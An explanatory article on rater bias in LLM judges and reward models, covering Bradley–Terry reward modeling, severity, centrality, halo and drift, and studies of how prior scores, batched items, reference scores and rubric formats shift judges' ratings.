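# Measuring and correcting rater bias in reward models and language model judges

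## What is a rater effect, and why does it matter when the rater is a model?

A rater is a person or machine that scores a piece of work, such as an essay examiner or a contract worker who grades a chatbot's answers. A rater effect is a systematic pattern in the ratings that comes from the rater and not from the work. For example, one examiner might mark everybody down, while another almost never awards the top grade. Educational testers have long worried about rater effects, and research on them was already three-quarters of a century old when *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) cataloged them.

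Language models now do a lot of this rating, and their mistakes follow patterns too. Anyone who uses their scores has to work out how much of a score is due to the text and how much to the model that graded it.

### Judges and reward models

AI raters come in two main kinds. One is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, label or compare texts. The prompt typically contains the task, the text to grade and a rubric, and the model writes its score as ordinary text. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), for example, the judge reads one answer and returns a number from 0 to 5, and an answer needs 4.0 to pass.

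The same paper lists uses for such scores. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, use them to compare models, and companies use them to filter content. In a revision loop, a draft is rewritten until the judge's score reaches a threshold. Judges also arbitrate between AI agents working on the same task and label data for training new models.

A reward model is trained on preference data to score responses, and its scores then guide the training of another model. Preference data records which of two or more responses a rater preferred, or consists of ratings from which a developer can derive such preferences. Developers need this data because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data "the proxy signal we use to tune our models."

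OpenAI's early work on summarization is an example of the whole procedure. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes how the researchers first collected human judgments comparing pairs of summaries, then trained a reward model to predict those judgments, and finally trained a summarizing model to earn high scores from the reward model.

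How does a pile of choices become a number? The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and originally served to rank competitors such as sports teams. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ two responses to it, and $r(x,y)$ the reward. The probability that a rater prefers the first response is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

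Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y^{+}$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y^{-}$ the one that the rater turned down. If the model already puts the preferred response 2 ahead, the penalty is about 0.13. If it puts that response 2 behind, the penalty is about 2.13. In the standard design, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets out, the reward model is itself a language model, and the reward is its numerical output at the last token of the response.

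The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A reward of 3.2 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt, whereas a judge's score of 3.2 on a rubric from 0 to 5 is supposed to mean something on its own.

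The Bradley–Terry formula has no explicit term for the human raters, but it can be derived from assumptions about their biases. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one such derivation. It assumes that each response has a true value, and that each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. The formula follows if the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses has a standard logistic distribution, independently for every comparison.

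This is a strong assumption, and whether it holds depends on the kind of rater effect. If a harsh annotator takes one point off everything, the point comes off both responses and cancels. It may not cancel when a developer builds preferences from ratings by different people, since a harsh rater may have scored one response and a kind rater the other. Annotators may also share a taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most labelers do this, their biases no longer average out to zero across comparisons, and the reward model learns to reward confidence.

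Reward models and LLM judges overlap. The preferences used to train a reward model may come from people or from a prompted LLM, and if they come from an LLM, its biases can pass into the reward model. Some developers don't use a separate scoring network. *APLOT* (2025) describes generative reward models, in which an LLM writes out a judgment between responses. In some versions, the model being trained is also the judge.

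### Severity, centrality, halo and drift

The vocabulary for rater effects comes from educational testing, and most of it carries over to models without trouble.

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than others on the same material; leniency is the opposite. A judge that gives a 3 to every essay that other raters give a 4 is severe. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, reports that specialists generally consider severity and leniency the most pervasive and damaging rater effect.

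Centrality is a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so excellent and mediocre work get similar scores.

Halo is the spread of one general impression across scores that should be separate. For example, a rater impressed by an essay's opening might give it high marks for grammar, organization and evidence, even though the evidence is thin. Halo is hard to measure because good writers do tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore defines it as the correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what true ability explains.

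Drift is a change in a rater's scoring from one occasion to another. For example, a model judge might give an essay 70 in March and 62 in June, after the provider has updated the model. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) notes that the same problem arises whenever one automated scoring engine replaces another, even if the new engine is an improved version of the old one.

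A rater's severity can differ between conditions or kinds of material. For example, a rater might be strict with poems and lenient with computer code. Testing specialists call this differential rater functioning.

Rater effects are worse when the rater is a model, partly because there are fewer raters. Testing companies employ very large pools of trained raters, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish observe that a few erratic ones do not shift the scores in a particular direction, because the great majority agree on the rubric. They add that the pools of annotators in AI work may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated. An LLM judge is often the only rater, so any bias it has can affect every text it grades. Sunkavalli warns that calling one judge repeatedly makes its score more stable but not more accurate.

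### Why correlation cannot reveal severity

Developers usually check a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, gathers 13 studies that did this and finds correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. These correlations don't measure severity, as a few invented scores on a scale from 1 to 7 show.

| | Human | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
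|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Text 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Text 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Text 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Text 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Correlation with human scores | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Texts scoring 4 or more | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Judge A reproduces the human scores, and Judge B scores every text one point lower. Both correlate perfectly with the human scores because Pearson's correlation subtracts each rater's mean from that rater's scores, which removes any constant offset. It then divides by each rater's spread, so Judge C, which shows clear centrality, also gets a correlation of 1.00.

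Rater effects can also be large when the rater is a model. Sunkavalli found that the severity of 12 judges spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point essay scale, even though their correlations with human scores all lay between .47 and .56.

Whether Judge B's one-point offset matters depends on how the scores are used. If a developer only wants to know which of the five texts is best, Judge B is as good as Judge A. If a text needs a 4 to pass, Judge B fails two texts that the human rater would pass. The offset also matters when scores from two judges, or from two versions of one judge, are ranked together.

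A measure of agreement works better than correlation here. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give exactly the same score, corrected for chance matches: $\kappa = (P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed share of matches and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Judge B never matches the human rater, so its kappa is 0. Judge C matches on two texts out of five and gets 0.29. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of test to 54 models, using answers to factual questions. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual human raters about as well as those raters agreed with each other, or better.

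Still, kappa does not show what kind of error a judge made. Judges B and C both score badly on it, for different reasons, and neither figure shows whether the judge was too harsh or too lenient. Two judges who are both a point too harsh will agree closely with each other. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) makes the general point that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of a rater's inaccuracy.

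Comparing the raters' means is enough to correct the scores in the table, because every rater scored every text. When different raters score different texts, a low mean may reflect a harsh rater or a weak batch of texts, and separating the two requires a statistical model such as the many-facet Rasch model.

A judge's severity is also always relative to particular raters, and no statistic removes this difficulty. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two human panels. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' pooled ratings were reliable, so random noise does not explain the gap. A claim that a judge is severe or accurate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans the judge was compared with.

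### Anchoring

The effects described so far, such as severity, persist whatever else is in the judge's context. Anchoring depends on the context, because it shifts a judgment towards a number the judge has already seen.

The classic demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participant. The participant first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave an estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to people starting from the number they have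 and adjusting too little.

An LLM judge with the same weakness would score a given text more harshly when the prompt contains a low number than when it contains a high one. In testing, this is called differential rater functioning, and here the number is the condition.

Papers on automated scoring also use "anchor" in two senses unrelated to anchoring bias. Sunkavalli's "anchor essays" are texts with trusted human scores, used to place a judge on the human scale; "calibration set" is a safer name for them. In some pairwise benchmarks, the anchor is a fixed model whose answers the judge compares with those of every other model.

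The numbers in a judge's context can come from several sources. The first is a prior score, a rating given earlier to the same text or to another candidate, that the rater can see. Revision loops routinely produce prior scores. For example, a draft scores 2.5, the writer or the writing model revises it, and the judge receives the new version with a note that this is the second attempt and that the first scored 2.5. It is not obvious that human raters should ignore such a note. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which seeing prior scores helped raters to calibrate when individual ratings were noisy.

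A reference score is a score attached to an example or a reference answer in the judge's prompt. It is there to show the judge what a 5, for example, looks like, so the judge should take it into account. It becomes a source of bias if the number itself pulls the new score, beyond the effect of what the example shows about quality.

The last kind of number is incidental, such as a ticket number or a date in the page header, and carries no information about quality. This case is the most similar to the wheel of fortune and the easiest to assess. If changing the ticket number systematically changes the score, the judge has made an error, because the number is not evidence of quality.

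## Does an earlier score left in the context shift a judge's rating?

An earlier score left in the context lowered the ratings of seven of the eight judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. Their experiment imitates a revision loop.

### Twenty texts and random prior scores

The experiment keeps each text fixed and changes only the information about its history. The judge scores the text from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

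- The prompt contains the task, the answer and the rubric, with no information about earlier attempts.
- The prompt also contains a notice that the answer is a revision.
- The prompt contains the revision notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, below the pass mark of 4.0, because in a real loop an answer that passes does not go through another round. The prompt presented the number as a genuine earlier rating. Since the text never changed and the number was unrelated to its quality, a judge that rated each text independently would give the same average score in all three conditions.

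The judges scored 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, pieces of creative writing and answers to factual questions. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote them to be "competent but not exceptional", and the researchers replaced any that came out uniformly excellent or poor. Each of the eight judges scored every text 100 times in each of the three conditions at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Of the resulting 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

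The evidence is narrower than the number of calls suggests, because even a hundred calls on one text give a precise average only for that text. The researchers therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the 20 texts rather than the individual calls. But all 20 texts are middling to good, so the results may not apply to terrible or brilliant work.

### Lower scores and fewer passes

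The table compares the full metadata (revision notice, attempt number and prior score) with no metadata.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
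| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost the most points, but its wide interval means that the loss varied a great deal from text to text. Larger or more expensive judges were not consistently less affected. In the Llama family, the smallest model shifted most, the middle one not at all, and the largest very slightly.

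The effect on pass rates depends on how many texts lie close to the pass mark. Ratings from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B fell by about the same number of points, but Qwen's pass rate fell almost three times as far. The changes in pass rate for the last two judges in the table could be due to chance.

The size of the drop also depended on the type of text. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.34 for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but only 0.05 for code reviews. Temperature made little difference.

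A ceiling effect cannot fully explain the drop in scores. If a judge already gives a text nearly 5 out of 5, almost any disturbance will lower the score, so Kapetanovic and colleagues looked only at the 60 pairs of judge and text whose average without metadata lay between 3.0 and 4.5. The score still fell in 50 of the 60, by 0.23 points on average.

### Does the size of the prior score matter?

If a judge starts from the prior score and adjusts, as Tversky and Kahneman thought people do, then a prior score of 1.0 should lower its rating more than a prior score of 3.9 does. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked for this effect in the probabilities behind GPT-4.1's answers. Before a language model writes a token (a word, part of a word or a digit), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probabilities just before the judge writes its score show how close it was to writing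 a different one.

The researchers picked one creative-writing text on which the effect was strong. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a 93% probability and the digit 4 a 7% probability. With the full metadata, the probability of the digit 4 rose to nearly 100%. Changing the prior score between 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 made no visible difference. The average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice alone, and 4.36 with the full metadata.

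Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like pattern, in which the score drops once the metadata appears and then hardly varies with the prior score. They do not claim that the pattern is general. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of it, and the two larger Llama models showed no real shift on the texts examined.

Another limitation of the probe is that it covers only the first digit of the score. GPT-4.1's scores averaged 4.36 and their first digit was practically always 4, so it was writing decimals. These could have risen and fallen with the prior score without changing the first digit.

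In another experiment in the same paper, by contrast, the size of the prior score mattered a lot when GPT-4.1 scored a summary with the same four prior scores. Its average rating was 4.25 without metadata and 3.82 with it. The fitted rating rose by 0.27 for each extra point of prior score, from about 3.4 at a prior score of 1.0 to about 4.2 at 3.9.

### Harshness or pull?

The drop has two possible explanations. One is anchoring in the usual sense, in which the judge moves the new score towards the old one. The other is that the judge marks anything labeled as a revision more strictly, whatever its earlier score.

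The main experiment does not distinguish general harshness from a pull toward the earlier score. The texts would normally score between 3 and 5, while the prior scores averaged about 2, so both explanations predict a lower rating. The full metadata also includes an attempt number, which might have its own effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not isolate the effect of the earlier score.

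A little algebra shows what is missing. Let $s_0$ be a judge's average score for a text without metadata, $a$ the prior score, and $s(a)$ the average score with metadata. A simple model is

$$s(a) = s_0 + h + w\,(a - s_0).$$

Here $h$ is the part of the shift that doesn't depend on the earlier score's value, so harshness means a negative $h$. The weight $w$ measures how strongly the earlier score pulls the rating toward it, from 0 if the judge ignores its value to 1 if the judge copies it. Suppose a text scores 4.4 without metadata and 4.0 when the earlier score averages 2.0. Harshness alone ($h = -0.4$, $w = 0$) and pull alone ($h = 0$, $w \approx 0.17$) fit this drop equally well.

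To separate the two, one needs to know how the score changes with $a$, and the two small experiments on GPT-4.1 provide this. For the summary, $w$ is 0.27 and the prior scores averaged 2.48. Pull alone would therefore change the score by 0.27 × (2.48 − 4.25), or −0.47. The actual change was −0.43. Pull accounts for all of it, and $h$ is about zero. For the creative-writing text, $w$ appears to be about zero, at least as far as the first digit shows, which leaves $h$ at −0.64. So the same judge looks like a clear case of anchoring on one text and a clear case of harshness on another. A calculation from two texts, which assumes a straight line, should not bear much weight. But it does count against any account on which GPT-4.1 simply reacts to the presence of a score. (An added warning to disregard the metadata removed the slope for the summary and left the overall drop, another hint that the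 two components can come apart.)

A better experiment would include high prior scores. Take a text that a judge scores at 3.5 when it sees no metadata, and keep the attempt number and the layout the same throughout:

| Prior score beside the revision notice | Prediction from harshness | Prediction from pull |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lower | No change |
| 1.5 | Lower | Lower |
| 3.5 | Lower | No change |
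| 5.0 | Lower | Higher |

The row with a prior score of 5.0 is the most informative, because harshness would lower the new rating and pull toward the prior score would raise it. That row would also help identify a judge that is strict only with drafts that failed, since such a judge would lower its rating equally after a 1.5 and a 3.5 but not after a 5.0. A further condition would replace the prior score with an irrelevant number, such as a ticket number. Kapetanovic and colleagues say their own study needs this comparison.

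The analysis would have to treat each judge separately, because averaging across judges can hide opposite effects. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) asked six judges to rate the same answers twice, once without added context and once alongside statements about the same question that the researchers had written and attributed to six named people. The added statements changed the ratings, but in opposite directions for different judges.

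### When the prior score can be high

*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) tested high prior scores as well as low ones. Three models reviewed 98 research papers from the health professions and scored them from 1 to 4. The prompt included a score that supposedly came from a specialized screening model, and the researchers tried all four values for each paper.

The final score matched the supplied one in 32% of cases, and the correlation between them was 0.32. The models were not simply copying the supplied score, but it did move their scores, up as well as down. In one set of runs, the researchers supplied the score that human experts had given. Llama-3.1-8B had originally scored too low in 68 cases, and the supplied score brought 31 of them up to the experts' score. It also brought down 38 of the 82 scores that had been too high. Some of these corrections might have happened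 in a rerun without the supplied score, because the model's output was partly random. Still, harshness cannot explain why higher supplied scores went with higher final scores.

The prompt instructed the models to treat the supplied score as a Bayesian prior, a starting estimate to revise only on substantial evidence, so a model that moved its rating towards that score was following instructions. The study shows that a supplied score can pull judges' ratings in both directions, but not that it would do so if it were left in the context without that instruction.

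It also shows why reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to detect the effect. When a supplied score raised a rating, the written review changed to match, with more sentences about the paper's strengths and fewer about its weaknesses. Someone who read only the final review would see apparently good reasons for the rating.

### Wrong labels in a compliance system

The last part of the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, which uses labels instead of scores, gives better evidence that an earlier rating moves a judge's rating toward it. It uses 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns, which people had labeled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier built on Llama-3-8B had labeled about half of the cases correctly. GPT-4.1 then judged them all again.

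The older classifier had been wrong in 222 cases. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it was given no metadata, and 23.0% when it was given only a notice of revision. When the metadata also contained the old, wrong label, it corrected only 11.3%, and the share of cases where it repeated the old mistake rose from 65.8% to 81.5%. The notice alone evidently made no difference here, whereas it lowered the score of the creative-writing text by 0.2 points.

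For the 219 cases that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers put one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without metadata, it switched to the supplied wrong label in 17 (10.2%).

Greater strictness doesn't easily explain these flips. GPT-4.1 had a net loss of 17 correct answers and a net gain of 16 answers that agreed with the supplied label. If the metadata had only made the model stricter, the lost answers would have moved towards "prohibited", whichever label was in the prompt. Because the researchers chose that label at random, only about half of the lost answers would then have matched it, but nearly all of them did. This result comes from one model on one company's data, and the metadata again contained more than the label.

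### Several scores in one call

A prior score need not come from an earlier round. Developers often save money by asking a judge for several scores at once, either for different criteria or for different texts. The judge then writes its scores one after another, and each score becomes part of the context for the next. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the scores, the probability of the whole answer is

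$$P(y_1, \dots, y_k \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The third score can depend on the first two, and nothing in the architecture of a standard language model prevents it.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single answer. They found a correlation of 0.979 between its coherence and consistency scores, compared with 0.315 between the human scores, and described this as an anchoring effect.

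That conclusion was premature, because halo would produce the same correlation even if each score came from a separate call. Not all LLM judges show such a high correlation, either. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judges separated the same four criteria about as sharply as human experts did, and much more sharply than crowdworkers did.

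Changing the order of the criteria is a stronger test. When Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence from first to fourth place, the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and those of experts fell only slightly, from 0.400 to 0.368. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, ran a larger version with six open-weight judges, including two from the Qwen3.5 family, released in 2026. They rotated the criteria so that each one appeared equally often in every position. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between the best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the judge and the kind of text, and reached 0.80 at most.

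Since the texts and scales stayed the same, the order of the criteria must have caused these shifts. But changing the order affects both which scores the judge has already written and where the criterion appears in the list, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

Checking several criteria in one call can also make a judge more lenient. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared checking a rubric's criteria one at a time with checking them all in one call. The single call reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to decide that a text met a criterion. The size of this increase depended on the criterion's place in the list. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tests judges from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 families, checks criteria separately in its main runs, citing the risk of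 halo.

### Several texts in one call

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) give the clearest demonstration that one verdict affects the next, because they edited the verdicts directly. They gave models batches of 25 items to grade in one prompt. The models rated social-media comments for harm, graded students' short answers, and assigned star ratings to reviews.

A judge's rating of an item can depend on which other items are in the same batch. One student wrote that an organism's optimum condition "is in his range of tolerance", which human graders marked as correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it as correct when it graded the answer alone. In two random batches it marked the same answer as only partly correct, and in a third as correct, each time with high confidence. Across five modest-sized models, putting the items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harmful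 comments and student answers. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, changed only 4% to 8%. Four larger models were somewhat steadier, at 6% to 15%.

Xie and Alanwar then stopped a model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item. They replaced its earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch, left all the texts unchanged, and read off the probabilities for the next verdict. This changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the other texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. Lowering each earlier verdict by one level where possible changed between 8% and 54%.

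So the earlier verdicts influence the next grade beyond the effect of the texts around them, but these figures don't show in which direction. A run of low grades might pull the next grade down, or it might push it up by making the next text look good by comparison.

The usual checks would miss all this. Across the same models and tasks, a standard measure of how well the scores rank items in line with human labels (AUROC) changed by no more than 0.033 between single items and batches. Xie and Alanwar explain why with a model in which each item has a continuous underlying score and passes if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is at the median and the context contributes a share $D$ of the variance in scores. The share of decisions that differ between two random contexts is then

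$$\frac{\arccos(1 - D)}{\pi}.$$

If the context contributes 1% of the variance in scores, 4.5% of decisions change. If it contributes 10%, 14.4% change. An influence that looks negligible in the scores can therefore reverse many decisions, mostly on borderline items. Easy tasks have fewer such items, and for star ratings, where the models nearly always agreed with the true rating, new batches changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

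### Newer models

All eight judges in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but used yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. The models answered questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers presented as the model's own.

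Earlier answers in the context changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3% of comparisons, and five had about as much effect as fifty. The effect was smaller but still present in newer and larger models. The standardized effect was 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.17 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

After a history with 90% "no" answers, the probability of "no" changed by 0.113. After a history split evenly between "yes" and "no", it changed by 0.101 in the same direction. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from having any history at all rather than from the earlier verdicts themselves.

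The direction of this shift is unclear. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", but the paper's formula subtracts the probability of "no" in a fresh conversation from its probability after the history, and the result is negative, which would mean that "no" became less likely. A follow-up on two small models fits the formula better than the description, since "yes" became more likely after both mostly negative and mostly positive histories. Until somebody resolves this discrepancy, the study is good evidence that earlier verdicts influence recent models' later ones, but not that they make the models harsher.

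## Do scored reference answers and irrelevant numbers shift ratings?

A score attached to a reference answer can shift a judge's ratings, and a number printed on an image can shift them by several points out of ten. There is much less evidence on truly irrelevant numbers, because the numbers in these experiments nearly always look like ratings or come with an instruction.

### Changing the scoring prompt

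In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) define scoring bias as a shift in a judge's scores when the scoring prompt changes but the text under review stays the same. Their standard prompt has a 1-to-5 rubric and no reference answer. They reversed or shuffled the rubric, replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals, and added reference answers with a score from 1 to 5.

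Five judges scored responses from four benchmarks, two of which include human scores. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with the human scores on one of them, BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 responses.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Rubric from 5 to 1 | Shuffled rubric | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
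| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.484 | 0.481 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.511 |

These changes are small and vary in direction. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o a little and hurt both Qwen judges. Li and colleagues still recommend unconventional formats, such as a reversed rubric, and warn that shuffling tends to hurt every judge. Their results don't support that warning, since GPT-4o did best with the shuffled rubric.

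The individual scores were much less stable than the correlations. Reversing the rubric changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores on BiGGen Bench and 29% of Qwen3-32B's, while GPT-4o often changed fewer than 25% of its scores when the prompt changed. Qwen3-8B's scores shifted by 0.53 points on average, counting unchanged scores as zero, so a score that changed usually moved by one level. The model's correlation with the human scores still rose slightly.

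The numbers used for the rating scale also affect scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numerical scale and converted the results to a common range. Shifting the range lowered scores by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and by 5.6 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Some irregular scales raised scores on other benchmarks. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) had already found that the range affected how Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models judged summaries.

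One possible cause is that language models favor certain numbers whatever they are grading. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this preference by asking five models for a random integer from the rating scale. A model with no preference would give every integer the same probability. The preferences varied with the model, the task and the range. Adjusting for them raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.34 to 0.38, but barely helped with ratings of chatbot answers. This preference is a rater effect but not anchoring, since it occurs without an earlier number.

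### Reference answers with a score

The score on the reference answer had a larger and more regular effect than the rubric's order or labels. When the reference score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give scores close to it. When the reference had full marks, their scores no longer clustered around the reference score, and agreement with human scores was at or near its highest. Part of this difference may not be real, at least for DeepSeek-V3, because it gave a 5 to more than half of the responses on one benchmark even without a reference, so a pull towards 5 would be hard to detect.

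The experiment changed the text of the reference answers along with their scores, so it can't establish that the judges anchored on the number. The benchmarks supply only full-mark reference answers, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produce the worse ones. For example, one model wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description of a 2, and the other checked that it did. The judges may have reacted to the poorer text, the lower score or both. To find out, somebody would have to keep the reference text and change only its score.

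### A scored example added on purpose

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) deliberately use the influence of a scored example. They put one in the prompt, hoping the judge will apply the scale more consistently.

They tested this on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each question comes with four responses, one of them correct. The judge, GPT-5.4 in these runs, scores each response separately from 1 to 10. It gets a question right only if the correct response scores higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counts as a failure. For each question, the researchers picked another question at random, usually from the same category, and had the judge score a response to it. They then showed the judge this scored example before it graded each of the four responses. The table gives the share of questions the judge got right.

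| Example in the prompt | One call per response | Average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad response | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Example from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With a single call, every kind of example beat the baseline, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. The baseline's margin of error is 2.1 points, so the smaller gains could easily be noise. Lail and Markham suggest that the bad response works best because a judge can more easily tell a response apart from a known bad one. They may be right, but the bad response beat the good one by only about 24 questions out of roughly 1,700. The example from another category did as well as the good response from the same category, which fits their view that the benefit comes from seeing the scale in use.

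Averaging eight calls eliminated the scored example's advantage. Lail and Markham's explanation is that both techniques reduce random variation in the scores, so the example adds little once averaging has removed most of that variation. A single sentence telling the judge what to look for, such as factual accuracy, still added 2.1 points after averaging. Combining that sentence with a scored bad response gave an accuracy of 82.6%, slightly below the 83.6% for the sentence alone.

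In the same paper, averaging eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even at temperature 0, which means that repeated calls did not return identical scores. Li and colleagues also ran their judges at temperature 0, so some of the scores that changed in the rubric experiment might have changed even if the prompt had not.

The accuracy test would miss most of the distortion a reference score can cause. All four responses to a question come after the same scored example, so if the example lowers every score by a point, the same response still wins. If the example drew the four scores closer together, it would reduce accuracy only by creating ties. The test therefore cannot show whether a scored example is safe to use when a text must reach a particular score to pass.

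### When does a reference score help?

A reference score should affect the ratings. If the same reference essay is scored 2 instead of 4, the scale is stricter, so a judge should score other essays lower. A shift in the average rating is therefore not enough to show bias.

The spread of the scores is more informative. Suppose a judge would give two essays a 3 and a 5 without a reference, and then sees a reference essay with a score of 2. If the judge infers that the scale is one point stricter than it had assumed, it gives the essays a 2 and a 4. If the number instead pulls its ratings halfway towards 2, it gives them 2.5 and 3.5. This halves the gap between the essays, although nothing in the reference suggests that they are closer in quality.

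The judges in Li and colleagues' experiment seem to have made the second kind of shift. Their scores clustered around the reference score, even though the responses varied as much as before. This looks like an error whether the reference answer's score or its text caused it, because a poor reference answer is no reason to give a good response a low score.

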